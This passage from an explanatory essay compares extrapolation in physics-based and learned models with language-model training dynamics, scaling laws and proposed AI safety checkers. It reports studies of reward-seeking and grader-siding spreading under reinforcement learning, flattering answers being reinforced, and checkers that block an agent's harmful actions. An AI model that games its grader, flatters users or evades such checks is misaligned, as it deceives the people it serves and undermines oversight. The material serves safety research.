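| Lagrangian network | 9.38 | 9.38 | 9.10 | 8.33 | 7.31 |
| Lagrangian network with a faster planner | 9.23 | 8.67 | 8.64 | 7.74 | 7.18 |
| Black-box network | 9.19 | 9.20 | 8.80 | 7.48 | 6.91 |
| Lagrangian network for a single rigid body | 9.05 | 8.26 | 7.98 | 6.83 | Failed |

The full Lagrangian network did best on every terrain, but its advantage over the black box was small. On the highest stairs, its reward was 0.40 higher, while the black box's reward had a standard deviation of 0.78 between runs. With the faster planner, which could run in real time, the Lagrangian network did worse than the black box on slopes and rough ground. Kotecha and colleagues don't report whether training left out any of these terrains, so these results may not test extrapolation.

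The black box's predictions got worse much faster as it predicted more steps ahead, although each model's error was measured on its own kind of state. Frequent replanning probably hid much of this difference, because the planner starts each new prediction from a fresh estimate of the robot's state.

The equation also doesn't specify the force of the ground on the feet, which matters most on stairs. That force is part of H, which an ordinary network learns. The rigid-body laws hold on any staircase, but the network has to predict the forces from an unfamiliar step. This explanation is an inference, though Kotecha and colleagues list ground contact among the things to add next. The model in the bottom row has a different problem. It uses a valid law but treats the whole robot as one rigid body, which leaves out the legs.

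Drones may face a similar difficulty in forward flight. In *Dreaming Falcon* (2025), a physics-informed model and a recurrent network both predicted a drone's motion accurately on data similar to their training data, but both failed on a 2.5-second test in which the drone moved from hovering to forward flight. Newton's laws relate forces to motion, but they don't specify the forces that air exerts on a moving drone.

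Engineers can also collect data in the new conditions. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) adapted a learned model of a legged robot with about 30 minutes of real data for each task, then retrained the controller inside that model. The original controller failed all five trials with a 15-kilogram load and all five on oiled ground. The retrained controller succeeded in four of five with the load and all five on oil. This is often the practical choice, but the model no longer has to extrapolate, and somebody has to run the robot in the difficult conditions first.

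### What would the state of a language model be?

Developers can measure everything inside a language model and know the formula that turns its input into its output, so in a narrow sense they know both its state and its law. But the formula contains billions of learned weights, and developers have to run the model on an input to learn its response. The formula doesn't offer a shorter way to predict whether an agent will cheat on an unfamiliar task.

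To model an agent the way we model the swing, we would need a few measurable quantities that determine what the agent does next, and a law for how they change. Researchers have not agreed on a set of such quantities. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) states that researchers lack a principled understanding of how agents will behave in new environments, given their training history. Brown and Young studied the question by experiment, training agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and testing them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

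So there is no known term to combine with a learned one. A modeller could still fit a neural ODE to records of an agent's behaviour, but the resulting model would be another black box.

### Equations for training

There is, however, an exact differential equation for a simplified form of training. *Gradient descent* repeatedly changes a network's weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. With infinitely small steps it becomes *gradient flow*:

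dw/dt = −∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, L is the loss, and ∇L gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. For a large network this equation has billions of variables, so solving it is no easier than training the network.

For very simple networks, researchers have solved it exactly. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli did so in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013), for networks without nonlinear units. The smallest example multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and has to learn to multiply by s. With a loss of (s − ab)²/2, gradient flow gives

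da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

If the two weights start out equal, their product u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation from the population example. Starting from u = 0.001, the network gets halfway to a target of s = 1 after about 3.5 units of time, and halfway to s = 3 after about 1.3. Networks of this kind therefore learn strong patterns before weak ones. The exact solution doesn't apply to the nonlinear networks used in language models.

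Some researchers now track how common a behaviour is instead of tracking the weights. They apply this to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If a behaviour appears in a share p of the answers and always scores better than the alternatives by the same amount, a standard equation from population biology, the *replicator equation*, gives

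dp/dt = k p(1 − p)

where k combines the behaviour's advantage with the speed of training. This is the logistic law again. A behaviour found in half of the answers spreads about 25 times as fast as one found in 1 percent of them. Results of training may therefore depend heavily on the starting model, and the post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores this "rich-get-richer" effect.

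*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests a replicator-type equation on real training runs. The developers fitted its learning constant on a single run. They then used measurements of the model before reinforcement learning to predict how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs. The predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79, which was higher than that of a simpler forecast based on the model's best result in several attempts.

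This is the closest parallel in language models to a mechanistic equation with a fitted parameter. It has a state and a form that doesn't come from curve fitting, and it successfully forecast new runs. But it predicts gains on the rewards used in training, not how the trained model will act on other tasks.

### Accounting for a change and forecasting it

Reinforcement learning can also spread behaviours that the reward doesn't target. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the *Price equation*, another result from evolutionary biology. For a trait that one can score from the answer alone, it gives

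change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

where s is the trait score of an answer, ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before, and Cov is their covariance.

Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers flatter the user. A training step makes each of these answers 1.2 times as likely and every other answer 0.95 times as likely. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2, or 0.04, so the share of flattering answers rises from 20 to 24 percent.

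Soubki and colleagues tested the Price equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half of the training hints were right, the trained models followed almost every hint in a test where all the hints were wrong. With four options, a hint that is right half the time beats guessing, so training rewarded following hints. The equation closely matched the measured change.

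But calculating ω requires the model after the training step, so the equation describes a change that has already happened and can't forecast the next one without further assumptions. Similarly, a river's water balance always holds but doesn't determine how fast the water drains.

It also assumes that no answer goes from zero probability to a positive one. This is rarely a problem in theory, because language models give almost any text some tiny probability. But researchers estimate the covariance from a sample of answers, which may not include a rare but dangerous behaviour.

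*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It splits the change in how common a trait is into separate training pressures, so developers can look for the one that spreads an unwanted trait. The researchers checked it on several training set-ups and models.

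The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward for its own sake. The post *Physics of RL* explains this with a toy model, in which a trick that works in one environment is reinforced only there, while reasoning about what the grader will reward can be reinforced in every environment. Even if such reasoning is very rare at first, enough variety can make it dominate.

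Findings about one model's training may not hold for another's. Apollo and OpenAI reported that versions of OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with their grader over users or developers as reinforcement learning went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. One replication on one model can't settle the matter, but it is a reason to retest a fitted training equation on each new model.

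### Scaling curves that agree and then diverge

A *scaling law* is a formula for how a model's loss falls as its size, training data or training computation increases. Researchers usually fit a power law to results from small models and extend it to larger ones. Scaling laws have been very useful, but they describe an observed pattern and are not derived from an established mechanism.

Curves that fit the data almost equally well can give very different predictions outside its range. Suppose the true loss is 1.5 + 2x^(−0.2), where x is the amount of computation relative to the smallest run. The simpler curve 3.5x^(−0.0915) stays within 3 percent of the true loss for x from 1 to 100. At x = 1,000,000, the true loss is 1.63, but the simpler curve gives 0.99, which is below the true loss's lower limit of 1.5.

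Two scaling laws for language models give very different results when extrapolated. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as computation to the power 0.73. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a power of about 0.5. With a thousand times more computation, the best model would be about 155 times larger under the first rule and about 32 times larger under the second. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed Gopher, which used about the same computation but had four times as many parameters and was trained on much less text.

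In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced much of the disagreement to the earlier study's use of small models and its exclusion of the parameters that represent words. When they simulated the later law under those conditions, they got an exponent close to the earlier one, so the two laws are similar for small models but diverge for large ones.

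Extrapolation can also work well over a shorter distance. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the most important part of the weight change during reinforcement learning follows a nearly straight line. Extending that line from early in a run kept more than 96 percent of the reasoning performance and made training up to 2.5 times faster. The pattern appeared in eight models and with seven training algorithms. But a straight line can't predict a sudden change in behaviour that shows no sign early in the run.

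The lesson from the physical models applies here even without an equation. A developer can set aside the largest models as test data, fit several curves to the rest, and check whether the curves already disagree at the next scale.

### Modelling the world around the AI

Some safety proposals treat the AI as a black box and use a separate model to predict how its actions would affect the world, so they don't need an equation for the AI's behaviour.

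In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe one approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. They argue that a proof can cover every situation in the model, while tests can cover only some.

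Suppose an AI controls a dam's gates, and the specification requires the water to stay below the top. A verifier could prove that it will for every river flow the world model can produce. But if the world model were one of the Swiss LSTMs, the proof might cover no flow above 60 mm a day, although the training records include one of 183 mm. At higher flows, the dam could overflow even though the proof was valid.

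Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the world model, but reply that the model doesn't have to be exact if it includes its own uncertainty, for example as a range of possible flows. They also want experts to be able to inspect the model, and they propose monitoring the system in use so that a safe backup can take over when observations contradict it. This is a reasonable answer for errors that show up gradually, but it helps less if the first observation to contradict the model is the flood itself, or if no safe backup exists.

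Samadi and Schuppert translate hybrid models into a form that separates what a physical law permits from what a network rates as plausible. They argue that physical laws should define what is permitted, because otherwise the amount of training data would affect how strictly the laws hold. Their experiment used yes-or-no classification, so the idea remains untested in an agent's world model.

Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of checker in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worry that AI agents trained to pursue goals could acquire harmful ones, so their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the available data. Another would answer questions by combining the theories' predictions, weighting each theory by its probability. Used as a safeguard, Scientist AI would estimate the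 probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if it is too high.

They avoid relying on a single world model because it could be wrong. In the population example, noisy data could fit both the logistic law and the Gompertz law, which forecast populations of about 100 and 1,530. If a population above 500 would be harmful and the checker gives the Gompertz law a probability of 10 percent, it estimates a 10 percent chance of harm and can refuse. A hybrid model with only the logistic law built in would have given no warning.

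This protection works only if at least one probable theory predicts the harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues prove limits on the risk by searching for theories that are both cautious and plausible, but their proofs assume that the true theory is among the candidates. If it is missing, the method could fail as SINDy did without the cubic term. Language models could propose more theories, but in the simulated worlds of *DiscoverPhysics*, even the strongest models consistently missed hidden particles.

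Theories that make similar predictions on familiar data often diverge in new conditions, so a checker that takes all of them into account may also block harmless actions when an agent is doing something new. Setting the threshold involves a trade-off between blocking harmless actions and allowing harmful ones.

Both proposals led to funded work. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, in 2024, and Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. The proposals themselves are designs and arguments, and neither reports an experiment in which such a checker supervised an advanced agent in unfamiliar conditions, so their reliability there can still only be inferred.

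Guarantees seem most realistic for physical systems. For the soft robot arm, an engineer could measure the physics model's error over the full range of loads and tilts, add a safety margin, and prove that the arm stays within certain limits. The proof would hold as long as the load stayed in that range and nothing broke. But an agent that sends emails and negotiates contracts affects the world mostly through other people's decisions. A useful world model would have to predict those decisions, and no established equation does.
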